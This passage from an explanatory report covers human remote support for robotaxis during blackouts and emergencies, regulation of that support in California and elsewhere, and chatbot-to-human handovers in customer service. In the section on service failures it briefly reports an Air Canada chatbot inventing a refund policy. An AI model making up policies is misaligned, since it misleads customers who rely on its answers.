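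When City News Service contacted Apollo Go, a customer service representative did not know about a widespread fault and asked for a vehicle number. That question is right when one car has broken down, but with 100 cars stopped, staff should already have had a list of them and told callers what was happening.

Crowds can also overwhelm a fleet. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, in the show's only parking area, and that the traffic jam trapped the city's shuttle buses. Some of the cars ran out of charge, and more remote workers would not have helped them. One drove over a lit firework and caught fire, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). Waymo had sent a field team and had staff in the city's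 operations centre, but tow trucks could not get through and clearing the cars took two hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

In November, several more Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco when heavy rain flooded the streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). This event was much smaller, but rain, like a blackout, affects every car in the area at once.

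### Which remedies would work?

The cheapest remedy is for cars to request help less often. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there account for dark traffic signals and need fewer confirmations. In the queue example, cutting requests from one every four minutes to one every 20 minutes helps more than hiring 30 extra workers. The drawback is that the software will sometimes misjudge a junction where a person would have noticed a problem. This may be acceptable, since Waymo says its cars recognise most dark signals without help, and remote workers also make mistakes.

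A blackout flag won't deal with every junction, though. When the lights fail, police may direct traffic by hand, and a car that has to follow an officer's gestures may still need help. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly because its cars had trouble with manually controlled intersections.

Waymo has also added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This should save time, because the company took nearly an hour to suspend rides after the surge began at about 5 p.m. But the alert covers only one kind of request, so it might have missed the jam on 4 July. An alert based on how long cars have been standing still would cover more kinds of trouble, including some that cause no requests.

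Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. This advice is easier to give in hindsight, because Waymo could not have known at 3 p.m. how long the power would be off. Still, suspending service too late can hold up an ambulance, which is worse than losing some fares and annoying some passengers by suspending it too early.

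Where the cars go also affects how many requests they make. Sending them all back to a depot makes them cross more dark junctions, and each crossing may lead to another request. A car that parks legally nearby needs no further answers. Waymo told the BBC that most active trips were completed before the cars returned to depots or pulled over, according to TransportXtra. Completing the trips was convenient for the passengers but kept cars on the road longer. On 4 July there was hardly anywhere to park, so the cars would have had to leave before the crowd arrived.

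Extra staff would help with almost any cause, but a company would have to pay them for many quiet days. It could instead train employees from other departments to answer simple requests during an emergency. These employees would need regular practice to answer quickly, because slow answers soon lengthen the queue, as the example shows.

When there are too few workers to help every car at once, a car blocking a fire engine should come before one parked at the kerb. Waymo told the March hearing that it was setting up a system to prioritise cars in this way and giving its hotline staff more training. The hotline needs its own staff because a surge in requests from cars will usually coincide with more calls from the police and fire service. The blackout can't explain all of the hotline's problems. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective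 response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that account for fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. According to EVwire, the mayor also wants companies to prove through testing that their services can handle unusually heavy traffic. A company could begin by simulating every car in a district requesting help within the same few minutes, and measure how long the last one waits. The test should include slow staff and a failed phone network, since the main lesson of the blackout was that other things can fail at the same time.

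### Getting stuck cars off the road

Some cars need a person to come and drive them away, or a tow truck if they can't move. SFCTA reports at least 63 cases after the blackout in which people had to retrieve Waymo cars. Waymo notes that some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Field crews are even easier to overload than remote staff because they have to travel. If ten crews each needed 30 minutes per car, including the drive, retrieving 63 cars would take more than three hours.

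Police and firefighters are often nearer, but each step in moving a car takes someone away from the emergency. In San Francisco, firefighters may first try to direct the car with hand signals. If this fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the remote employee can't move the car either, the company can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

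On 1 March 2026, after a gunman had killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and had stopped sideways across the road while trying to make U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs the rescue from a bystander's video:

- A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the car with his phone to contact Waymo.
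- About 30 seconds later he was able to get into the driver's seat.
- He needed nearly another minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage.

Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had taken another route, and local officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the delay had no significant effect on patient care or the overall response.

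This was close to the best case for such an arrangement. The officer was nearby, had a procedure to follow and reached Waymo at once. The car also had a steering wheel, so he could drive it into the garage, which would have been impossible with a Tesla Cybercab.

A similar rescue in Dallas went less smoothly. Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo* describes body camera footage of an officer trying to move a car near a fatal apartment explosion. He shouted at the car and reached in to grab the steering wheel, then pressed the support button and waited more than a minute. The remote employee called the situation "a minor issue". The officer got control of the car about three and a half minutes after he first approached it. A faster connection would not have prevented all of the delay, because part of it came from the employee not understanding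 how urgent the situation was.

### Who should do this work?

At the March hearing, San Francisco officials argued that moving disabled robotaxis is not the city's job. Mary Ellen Carroll, speaking for the emergency management department, complained that its responders were acting as roadside assistance, Futurism reports. Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relies too much on first responders. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo would free them for emergencies, and the company's incident specialist pointed to the 1,000 first responders it had helped train. Mahmood took this to mean that Waymo still expected the city to do the work.

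The problem began before the blackout. By August 2023, the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six cases of responders moving Waymo cars. In Redwood City, the highway patrol had told drivers to turn round, which a Waymo car could not do. A Waymo employee asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger, although the company has its own roadside team.

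Waymo can fairly reply that the police also help when an ordinary car breaks down in a dangerous place. In Austin, a private crew would have been very unlikely to arrive within three minutes. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transport, saw the officer's ability to get in and move the car as progress, since no such system had existed four years earlier. Forbidding officers to move robotaxis would only make the next blocked ambulance wait longer.

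However, most human drivers can move their own car when an ambulance comes up behind them. A robotaxi company saves the cost of that driver, so it should pay for whatever replaces them. Smith counts the responders' work, like the calls about sleeping passengers, as a subsidy for the industry. A federal bill announced after the July jam would require companies to run a hotline and prepare response plans, but it provides no extra funding for the public agencies whose staff would need training, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

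It is probably fairest for emergency crews to move a car when someone's safety depends on it, and for the company to do everything else and pay for the crews' time. Billing companies for each rescue would also give them a reason to keep enough field staff. The bill should depend on how long the crew was busy, including time on hold, because with a flat fee, a company would pay the same for a 53-minute call as for one it answered immediately. Cities may need state permission to charge, though. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, and Mahmood told the hearing that San Francisco can't regulate them either, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

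## What must a driverless fleet's human support be able to do by law?

In California, a driverless fleet's support staff must be able to answer an emergency call within 30 seconds, stop any vehicle, and move it as an emergency official directs or let the official move it. Germany and Great Britain rely on general duties instead of deadlines, and China sets a minimum number of staff per vehicle. None of the four jurisdictions requires companies to publish how often people intervene. UN Regulation 185 leaves rules on remote assistance for later, so governments are writing their own.

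### Who may do the work in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains most of the duties for remote staff, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services.

Under California's rules, a remote driver does at least part of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant only advises the vehicle, gives it a new goal, or tells it to reach a minimal risk condition. The state's DMV aligned both definitions with SAE International's after the industry objected to an earlier draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

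| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years, with limits on past violations, crashes and drink-driving | Any valid licence |
| Individual permit | The DMV issues one to each driver | None |
| Training | The company certifies the person for each type of task | The company certifies the person for each type of request |
| Tiredness | The company must explain how it reduces fatigue | No specific rule |

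The lack of a fatigue rule for remote assistants is a weakness, because most fleets use assistants, and Aurora's work 12-hour shifts. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, notes that even remote drivers have legal limits on their working hours only if they drive heavy vehicles.

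It isn't always obvious which job a remote worker is doing. Waymo has a tool that lets a worker make a stopped car creep forward. The worker decides when the car moves, which looks like driving, but doesn't continuously steer it or control its speed. If the DMV treated this as remote driving, every worker who used the tool would need a permit.

The DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that foreign driving licences meet the licence requirement, so Waymo can go on using staff in the Philippines. The rules require companies to test workers on the driving system, the tools and when to pass a problem to someone else, and to check that workers are ready for the requests they will receive. The rules don't expressly mention local traffic law, which the DMV could add to the required assessment.

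### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to send an order

Since 1 July 2026, companies have needed a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever their vehicles are on the road. Someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device so that an officer beside it can reach remote staff just as quickly.

These deadlines protect only emergency officials. Passengers must have a way to talk to staff, but the rules don't limit how long passengers wait or how long staff take to answer a request from the car itself. The rules also set no deadline for getting a vehicle out of the way once staff have answered the phone. Keeping officials on hold for a long time, as happened during the December 2025 blackout, would now break the rules, but answering promptly and then taking a long time to move the car might not.

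Answering nearly every call within 30 seconds takes more people than the total call time alone would require. Suppose an emergency line receives 12 calls an hour at random times, averaging five minutes each, which is exactly enough work to fill one person's time. The table uses the Erlang C formula, a standard way to calculate call-centre waiting times, which assumes random arrivals and variable call lengths.

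| People answering | Calls that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

If calls add up to one person's full-time work, it takes four people to answer more than 98% of them in time. If a blackout triples the calls, the same four people will miss the deadline for 46% of them. A company can reduce the cost by giving these employees other work they can drop immediately, but it still needs a reserve for emergencies.

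An official can mark an emergency zone by sending a company a "geofencing" message. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the company's cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. The company has two minutes to send this order to its fleet, but the rules set no deadline for the cars to be gone. At 25 mph a car travels 1.3 km in two minutes, so one that starts a kilometre away could drive into the zone before the order reaches it.

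Before a city can use the system, an official must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary details. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds are exempt from the geofencing rule, but driverless lorries still need the 30-second phone line. An order to leave doesn't help a car that is already stuck in a crowd, as many were after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July.

### What companies have to report

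The DMV used to learn about stuck vehicles only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations" monthly if they are testing driverless vehicles and quarterly if they run a commercial service. Each report includes how long the vehicle was stopped, what staff tried, and how the vehicle left the lane. It also includes whether the vehicle blocked emergency crews, stood on railway tracks, or was within 50 metres of another stuck vehicle from the same company.

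The definition covers only a driverless vehicle that stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Most of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the December blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Waymo might have reported only the 63 or so cases in which people retrieved a car, and possibly fewer, because some of those cars had parked out of the way.

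A car that blocked a lane for an hour while it waited for a remote assistant might not appear in the figures. But the reporting rules list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a way to clear a vehicle, so the DMV may want companies to include some of these cases. The DMV should clarify this, because otherwise two companies could count the same kind of stop differently.

To get a driverless permit, a company must also describe its remote assistance in a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. The description must include response times and the average and maximum connection delay, which Tesla and Aurora did not give Senator Markey. But the DMV doesn't ask for regular figures on how often remote assistants step in or how many of their answers are wrong.

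The public may see little of this. Companies submit a version with confidential business information blacked out. The rules don't require the DMV to publish that version, but people may be able to request it under the state's public records law.

From 1 July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January, but the adopted rules and the law firm Covington give July. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. After a traffic stop, the officer may leave the notice with the car's documents, so the DMV depends on the company to hand over evidence against itself. A notice carries no set penalty under the rules, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

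### Germany, Great Britain and China

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. If, for example, a parked lorry blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger traffic, and the car must not carry out any suggestion from the supervisor that would endanger people. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the car, and must contact any passengers without delay after it enters a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have technical qualifications, such as an engineering degree. California has no such requirement.

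Under the German procedure, a person decides whether to approve an action. The remote worker in Austin instead answered a factual question about a school bus, and may not have realised that "No" would send the car past it. The question "May the car pass this school bus?" would have made the consequence clear, though someone who misread the picture could still have said yes.

Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It treats the person at the remote controls as the vehicle's driver, with a driver's duties. This is clearer than California's approach, which licenses remote drivers but is less specific about who is responsible for their mistakes.

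In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles with no user-in-charge. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Ministers still have to settle the details in regulations and could choose either fixed response times or a more general duty.

China's transport ministry, by contrast, set a minimum staffing ratio in its 2023 trial guidelines. Fully automated taxis may operate in designated areas without an onboard supervisor if the city consents, but the company needs at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

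Requiring one staff member for every three cars makes sense if staff monitor the cars continuously, but it is harder to justify if they only answer requests. The ratio would provide a large reserve of staff for a blackout, but it wouldn't help if the connection between the cars and the staff failed. A minimum staffing level also becomes outdated as the software improves, so regulators would have to review it regularly.

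| | Who must be reachable | How fast | With what powers | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation | Within 30 seconds, for emergency officials | Stop the vehicle; let an official move it or move it as directed | Redacted records may be available on request |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | A technical supervisor | Without delay, but no number of seconds | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle | Authorities can obtain operating data and share some with researchers |
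| Great Britain | A licensed operator | Not yet settled | Detect and respond to problems; details not yet settled | The government must report on how automated vehicles perform |
| China, fully automated taxis | One remote safety officer per three vehicles | The national guidelines set a ratio instead of a time | Deal with emergencies remotely | No national duty to publish intervention rates |

### Proposals in Washington

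On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the federal regulator NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He accepted that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important back-up, but complained that companies advertise their vehicles as fully autonomous while keeping the amount of human help secret.

In Congress, the hotline bill that followed San Francisco's July traffic jam would require something like California's emergency line nationwide. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 aims to speed up the introduction of driverless vehicles by setting federal safety standards and strengthening NHTSA, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

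Federal standards could override some of California's rules, because a state may not set a different standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers. Covington thinks the requirement for a two-way voice device may be vulnerable because it concerns vehicle design. Rules about training staff and answering the phone look safer, because they concern how a company runs its fleet. The California Teamsters, a union, have also promised to challenge the state's rules in court.

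### How California restricted Waymo

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, the DMV persuaded Cruise, a General Motors company, to halve its fleet voluntarily after its robotaxis had blocked emergency crews. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began.

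The new rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet, hours, areas or types of road, or require staff on board. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and earlier restrictions and fixes had not stopped the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo pointed out there were no injuries or collisions at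 the closure. That is reassuring but doesn't undermine the DMV's decision, because the legal test concerns what is likely to happen next and there were workers on the road.

Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 20 November it issued a recall to update how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic.

Any rule about reaching remote staff is of limited use during a traffic break. Hogan explains that in this manoeuvre a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The officer is driving and can't stop to use a phone or a voice device. A car at 65 mph would also travel 870 metres in the 30 seconds that staff have to answer. The software therefore has to recognise the instruction and slow down by itself, even if a person confirms the meaning later.

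Obeying every gesture would be dangerous too. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer diverts it onto a road where it isn't allowed. A car could safely obey a signal to stop from almost anyone, at least at low speed, and get a remote worker's approval before obeying a signal to do something normally illegal.

### Should the law fix response times and make the figures public?

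A fixed response time like California's is easy to check, and it stops a company from excusing a long wait by pointing to the number of callers. Under a duty to respond "without delay", a company could argue that such a wait was reasonable, even though the police most need an answer when many people are calling. Companies can fairly object that a time limit may reward staff for answering quickly instead of solving the problem, but the DMV could also measure how long it takes to move the vehicle.

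The case for a deadline is much weaker when a car sends a question to the company's own staff. In Austin, the problem was a wrong answer, and a rule that rushed workers could lead to more wrong answers. A better rule would limit how long a car may block a lane and let the company decide how to meet that limit, whether with more staff or with software that requests help less often.

The companies' best argument against publishing intervention figures is that doing so could mislead people and make cars less safe. If the public ranked fleets by how often their cars requested help, a company could improve its position by programming its cars to proceed when uncertain. California used to collect similar reports of every "disengagement", meaning each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode for safety reasons or because of a failure. The California DMV dropped these reports because they included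 precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety.

But this is a reason to choose better figures. Companies could publish how long their vehicles blocked traffic, how quickly staff answered emergency calls, and how often a remote worker's wrong answer changed what a car did. They could give each figure per million miles, so that large fleets don't look worse just because they drive more. None of these figures would reveal how the software works. Waymo first called its blackout count a trade secret but later released it voluntarily, which suggests that the commercial harm was small.

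Some confidentiality is still reasonable because a safety case may contain details that would help a competitor or a hacker. The DMV plans to require outside reviewers, by contract, to keep those details secret. Companies' complaints about paperwork are also reasonable, since Covington notes that the new reports overlap with federal and other state ones. A shared format would reduce that burden and make the results easier to compare. The regulator should also check the figures against police and fire department records, because the Cruise case showed how much can depend on a company's own account.

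## When a chatbot or service robot fails, does a human employee repair the damage?

A human employee can often repair the damage if they take over early and have the power to fix the problem. In a large field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, customers were about as satisfied as usual when an employee took over a question that the chatbot couldn't handle. Customers who were already frustrated when the employee took over were much less satisfied, though some of them would probably have given low ratings anyway.

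### What repairing the damage involves

Service recovery is what a provider does to solve the problem and restore the customer's trust after a failure. The table applies its five parts to the case of the traveller whose airline cancelled her flight and whose son's wheelchair the chatbot couldn't rebook.

| Part | For the traveller | Can a chatbot do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the failure | Admitting that the chat can't rebook a wheelchair | Yes, if the software detects the failure |
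| Explaining | Telling her why the airline handles wheelchairs separately | Yes, if it has the correct information |
| Apologising | Saying sorry for the wasted time | It can produce the words, but she may not find them sincere |
| Fixing | Getting her, her son and the wheelchair onto the next flight | Only if it can change the relevant records |
| Compensating | Offering a refund or voucher | Yes, up to a limit set by the airline |

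Software can't acknowledge a mistake it doesn't detect, and the customer then has no reason to ask for an employee. For example, according to Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025), an Air Canada chatbot made up a refund policy, and the airline later had to give the customer $880 back.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of failure. In an outcome failure, the customer doesn't get what they came for, such as a room or a refund. In a process failure, they get it, but the service is slow or rude. An apology may be enough after a process failure, but after an outcome failure the customer still needs the room or the refund.

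### Does it help if a robot apologises?

*Robot service failure and recovery*, a research review, divides recovery into recovery by the robot itself and recovery through human intervention. Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2021) tested both in *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, using a series of online experiments with American adults. Participants imagined a hotel or restaurant where a robot served them slowly and inattentively (a process failure). Some saw a humanoid robot, with features such as a face and arms, and others saw one that looked like a machine. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The arrows in the table show how the average rating changed when the robot or an employee responded to the failure.

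| What was added | Participants | Humanoid robot | Machine-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot apologised | 205 | 3.58 → 4.51 | 3.83 → 3.69 |
| The robot explained that there had been a power cut | 189 | 3.59 → 5.04 | 4.38 → 4.46 |
| An employee apologised after the robot had done so | 212 | 4.00 → 4.27 | 3.42 → 4.61 |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the humanoid's apology, the humanoid's explanation, and the employee's apology for the machine-like robot. If the groups in each experiment were the same size, the test statistics imply effects of about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, respectively, which are medium to large by the usual standards.

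Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to warmth. People expect a humanoid to be friendlier, so they find its apology more believable. With a machine-like robot, a person has to supply the warmth. But the same expectation makes people more disappointed when a humanoid ignores them. In the explanation experiment, 58% of participants were willing to return after poor service from a humanoid that gave no explanation, compared with 83% for the machine-like robot. With an explanation, the humanoid's figure rose to 85%. The explanation therefore mostly repaired disappointment that the robot's human appearance seems to have caused.

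In the third experiment, an employee who had seen the incident apologized for it, while in the comparison group an employee only welcomed the guest. The guest had already checked in, so neither employee fixed anything, and the experiment doesn't show that an employee can fix a lost booking. Even the best result, 4.61, is only slightly above the middle of the scale. Choi and colleagues also had no group that received good service, so we can't tell how much of the damage the apology repaired.

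Customers may also judge a machine's failure more harshly than an employee's. In four experiments, Chen, Mohanty and colleagues compared failures by employees with failures by self-service technology, and concluded that people tolerate the human failures better (*To err is human*). Huang and Lo (2025) compared human staff, humanoids and machine-like robots in the same hotel failures to study how forgiveness and the expectation of a remedy affect dissatisfaction (*Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures*). An employee who takes over from a machine may therefore have more to make up for than one who takes over from a colleague.

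### When should customers learn that a person is available?

A company can tell customers at the start of a chat that human staff are available, or wait until the chatbot has failed. *Chatbots and service failure* (2022), by Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson, compared the two approaches in a study of 145 participants. Participants who were told only after the failure were more likely to deal with their feelings instead of the problem, which made them more inclined to be aggressive.

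The effect reversed among people who felt highly involved in producing the service, who reacted worse to the early offer. Dootson, quoted by QUT, the Australian university where she works, suggests that these customers may infer from an early mention that the company has staff but doesn't value its customers enough to start with a person. She still advises companies to disclose the option early. The reversal may not be reliable because there were only 145 participants, but a company could avoid the problem by giving customers a real choice between the chatbot and a person at the start.

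Scenario experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions. But participants report only how they think they would react, and none of them actually misses a flight or needs the refund to pay the rent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for tests with real robots in real businesses. They also excluded people who failed attention checks (41 of 246 in their first experiment), so the remaining participants may have paid closer attention than a tired hotel guest would. These studies can show the direction of an effect, such as whether a late offer makes people angrier, but estimating its size requires data from real customers.

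### The Alibaba experiment

The best field data come from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers on its Taobao marketplace into two groups. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised a language-model chatbot that handled some standardised questions by itself, and they dealt with all other chats as usual. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

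For the standardised questions, the chatbot shortened the average chat by about 15% but lowered the average customer rating by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, a second, hour-by-hour analysis found a reliable rise of 2.5 points.

To study handovers, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the chatbot's chats with similar chats that workers in the other group handled from the start. The table shows the differences. Its percentages for duration are calculated from the paper's logarithmic coefficients and differ somewhat from those in the paper's text. For example, a coefficient of −0.646 means that chats were 48% shorter, since e^−0.646 is 0.52, but the paper gives 64.6%.

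| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a question beyond the chatbot's ability | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The employee decided to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |

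When the problem was technical, employees brought ratings back to normal, even though the customers had already wasted time on a chatbot that couldn't help them. However, the chat took longer.

Surprisingly, the chats that no employee took over account for about two-thirds of the total drop in ratings, if we weight each change in rating by its share of the chats. A company that looked only at its handovers would therefore miss most of the dissatisfaction. Customers whose chats were not handed over were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked the chatbot's style.

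The result for frustrated customers is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues matched chats by topic, the tone and urgency of the first message, and facts about the customer and the worker, but a first message isn't enough to predict who will become frustrated later. They therefore compared frustrated customers with a group that included many who stayed calm. The frustrated customers would probably have given lower ratings whoever helped them. To measure the employees' effect, Alibaba would have had to hand over only a random half of a set of chats with frustrated customers. Employees may also have stepped in where they thought they could help, which would make their decisions look better than the software's.

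Timing probably does matter, though. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, after several useless exchanges, whereas employees stepped in much earlier. In the late takeovers, employees sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in technical cases, and did less to find out what was wrong or offer solutions, but they showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that people make less effort when a chat seems unlikely to succeed.

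Pay may have contributed to the difference. Alibaba's workers earned a quality bonus on their ordinary chats, but a flat amount for each chat of the kind the chatbot could handle, so they had little financial reason to spend time calming a customer down. Pay can't fully explain the difference, because the same rate applied to technical handovers, but a quality bonus for chats taken over from the chatbot would be easy to test.

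The chatbot also benefited the other customers of the workers who supervised it. The workers switched away from these customers less often, and the customers gave ratings 0.09 points higher. Average ratings across all chats did not clearly change, because the chatbot's chats were a small part of the total.

### What should trigger a handover?

A chatbot can hand a customer over to a human employee because the customer asks, its attempts keep failing, it has low confidence in its answer, or a mistake would be serious.

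Software that detects requests for a person by looking for the word "agent" will also react to "my travel agent told me to ask you". *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that counts clarifying questions and requests for a person over the whole conversation, then uses fixed rules to decide whether a handover is appropriate. The counts start again when the subject changes. This prevents an old problem from triggering a needless handover, but a customer who has failed with two different requests may have to fail all over again with a third before reaching a person. Counting failures across subjects as well would help.

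Failed attempts are a better trigger for calling an employee than angry language because they happen earlier. The traveller saw the same menu three times before the chat closed, and the software could have called someone after the second time.

A chatbot that is unsure what to do can sometimes ask an employee for help without handing over the conversation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how people and AI systems share work, gives the example of a customer who has two orders and asks to cancel one without specifying which. The software sends an employee a short question with a few possible answers, then carries on, much like a driverless car that gets remote assistance. If nobody replies in time, the software uses a default answer, which should be easy to reverse, such as cancelling neither order.

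The protocol also lets software decline to answer and pass the case on. If a chatbot does this often, the company may have given it too little information or written unclear policies, so the company should look for the cause before hiring more staff.

Companies also need to agree on what counts as a handover. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a test for whether a chatbot's reply connects the customer with a person. A transfer counts, and so does a ticket that a human specialist will handle, but a phone number or a link to a help page doesn't, because the customer has to start again. Without this distinction, a company could claim that its chatbot hands over every difficult case when it only gives customers a number to call.

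Recent systems can detect many of the cases that need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for the handovers of a chatbot built on a language model. Precision is the share of handovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary handovers that took place. Precision depends on how many customers need a person. Suppose 50 out of 100 do, and the software hands over 45 of them plus 5 of the others. Both measures are 90%. In an ordinary shop where only 10 out of 100 need a person, the same software would hand over 9 of those and 9 of the other 90, so half its handovers would be unnecessary. A manager might then make handovers harder to trigger, and fewer of the customers who need a person would reach one.

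### Weighing an error against the cost of a person

A simple rule is that the chatbot should hand over to a person when the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, is greater than the cost of using a person.

Suppose a chatbot error costs the company 40 and an employee costs 6 per case. The chatbot should then hand over a case when its chance of being wrong is above 6/40, or 15%. If it is right 90% of the time, keeping the case costs 0.10 × 40 = 4 on average, which is less than the employee costs. If it is right 80% of the time, keeping the case costs 0.20 × 40 = 8, which is more.

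The rule also explains why a chatbot should hand over high-stakes cases even when it is probably right. If losing the wheelchair booking would cost 400, the break-even error rate falls to 1.5%. But employees make mistakes too. If an employee gets 5% of the original cases wrong, the expected cost of using one is 6 + 0.05 × 40 = 8, so the chatbot should keep cases until its error rate reaches 20%.

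This all depends on well-calibrated confidence scores, meaning that the chatbot is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. If it is right in only 75% of them, the rule puts the cost of leaving each case with the chatbot at 4, when it is actually 10. The company then loses 4 per case compared with using an employee, while calculating that it saves money. A chatbot that is too cautious also wastes money. If it scores cases at 80% but gets 95% of them right, the company spends 6 on an employee to avoid an expected loss of 2.

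Even a score that is right on average can lead to bad decisions. For example, 100 cases might each have a score of 90%, with the chatbot right in 98% of the 75 routine cases and 66% of the 25 unusual ones, which averages 90%. The rule leaves all 100 to the chatbot, at a total cost of 400. If the company could tell the two kinds apart, it would leave the routine cases to the chatbot at a cost of 60 and give the unusual ones to employees for 150. The total would fall to 210, and far fewer customers with unusual problems would get a wrong answer.

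The company can check calibration by comparing past scores with the share of answers that were right. Complaints alone would miss many errors, because many people who get a wrong answer never complain or, like the Air Canada customer, don't know at the time that it is wrong. Having employees review a small random sample of the chats that the chatbot handled without an employee would give a fairer estimate.

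### What the employee needs

An employee who takes over should know who the customer is, what they asked for, and what the chatbot has already tried. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original request word for word, a summary of progress, the reason for the handover, the current state of the task, and next steps clearly marked as suggestions. The company should also pass on the result of any identity check, so the customer doesn't have to answer the same security questions twice.

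The customer's exact words matter because a chatbot's summary can repeat its mistake. If the chatbot mistook a question about a wheelchair for one about a seat, it may write in the summary that the customer wants a seat with more room. An employee who reads only the summary will start by solving the wrong problem.

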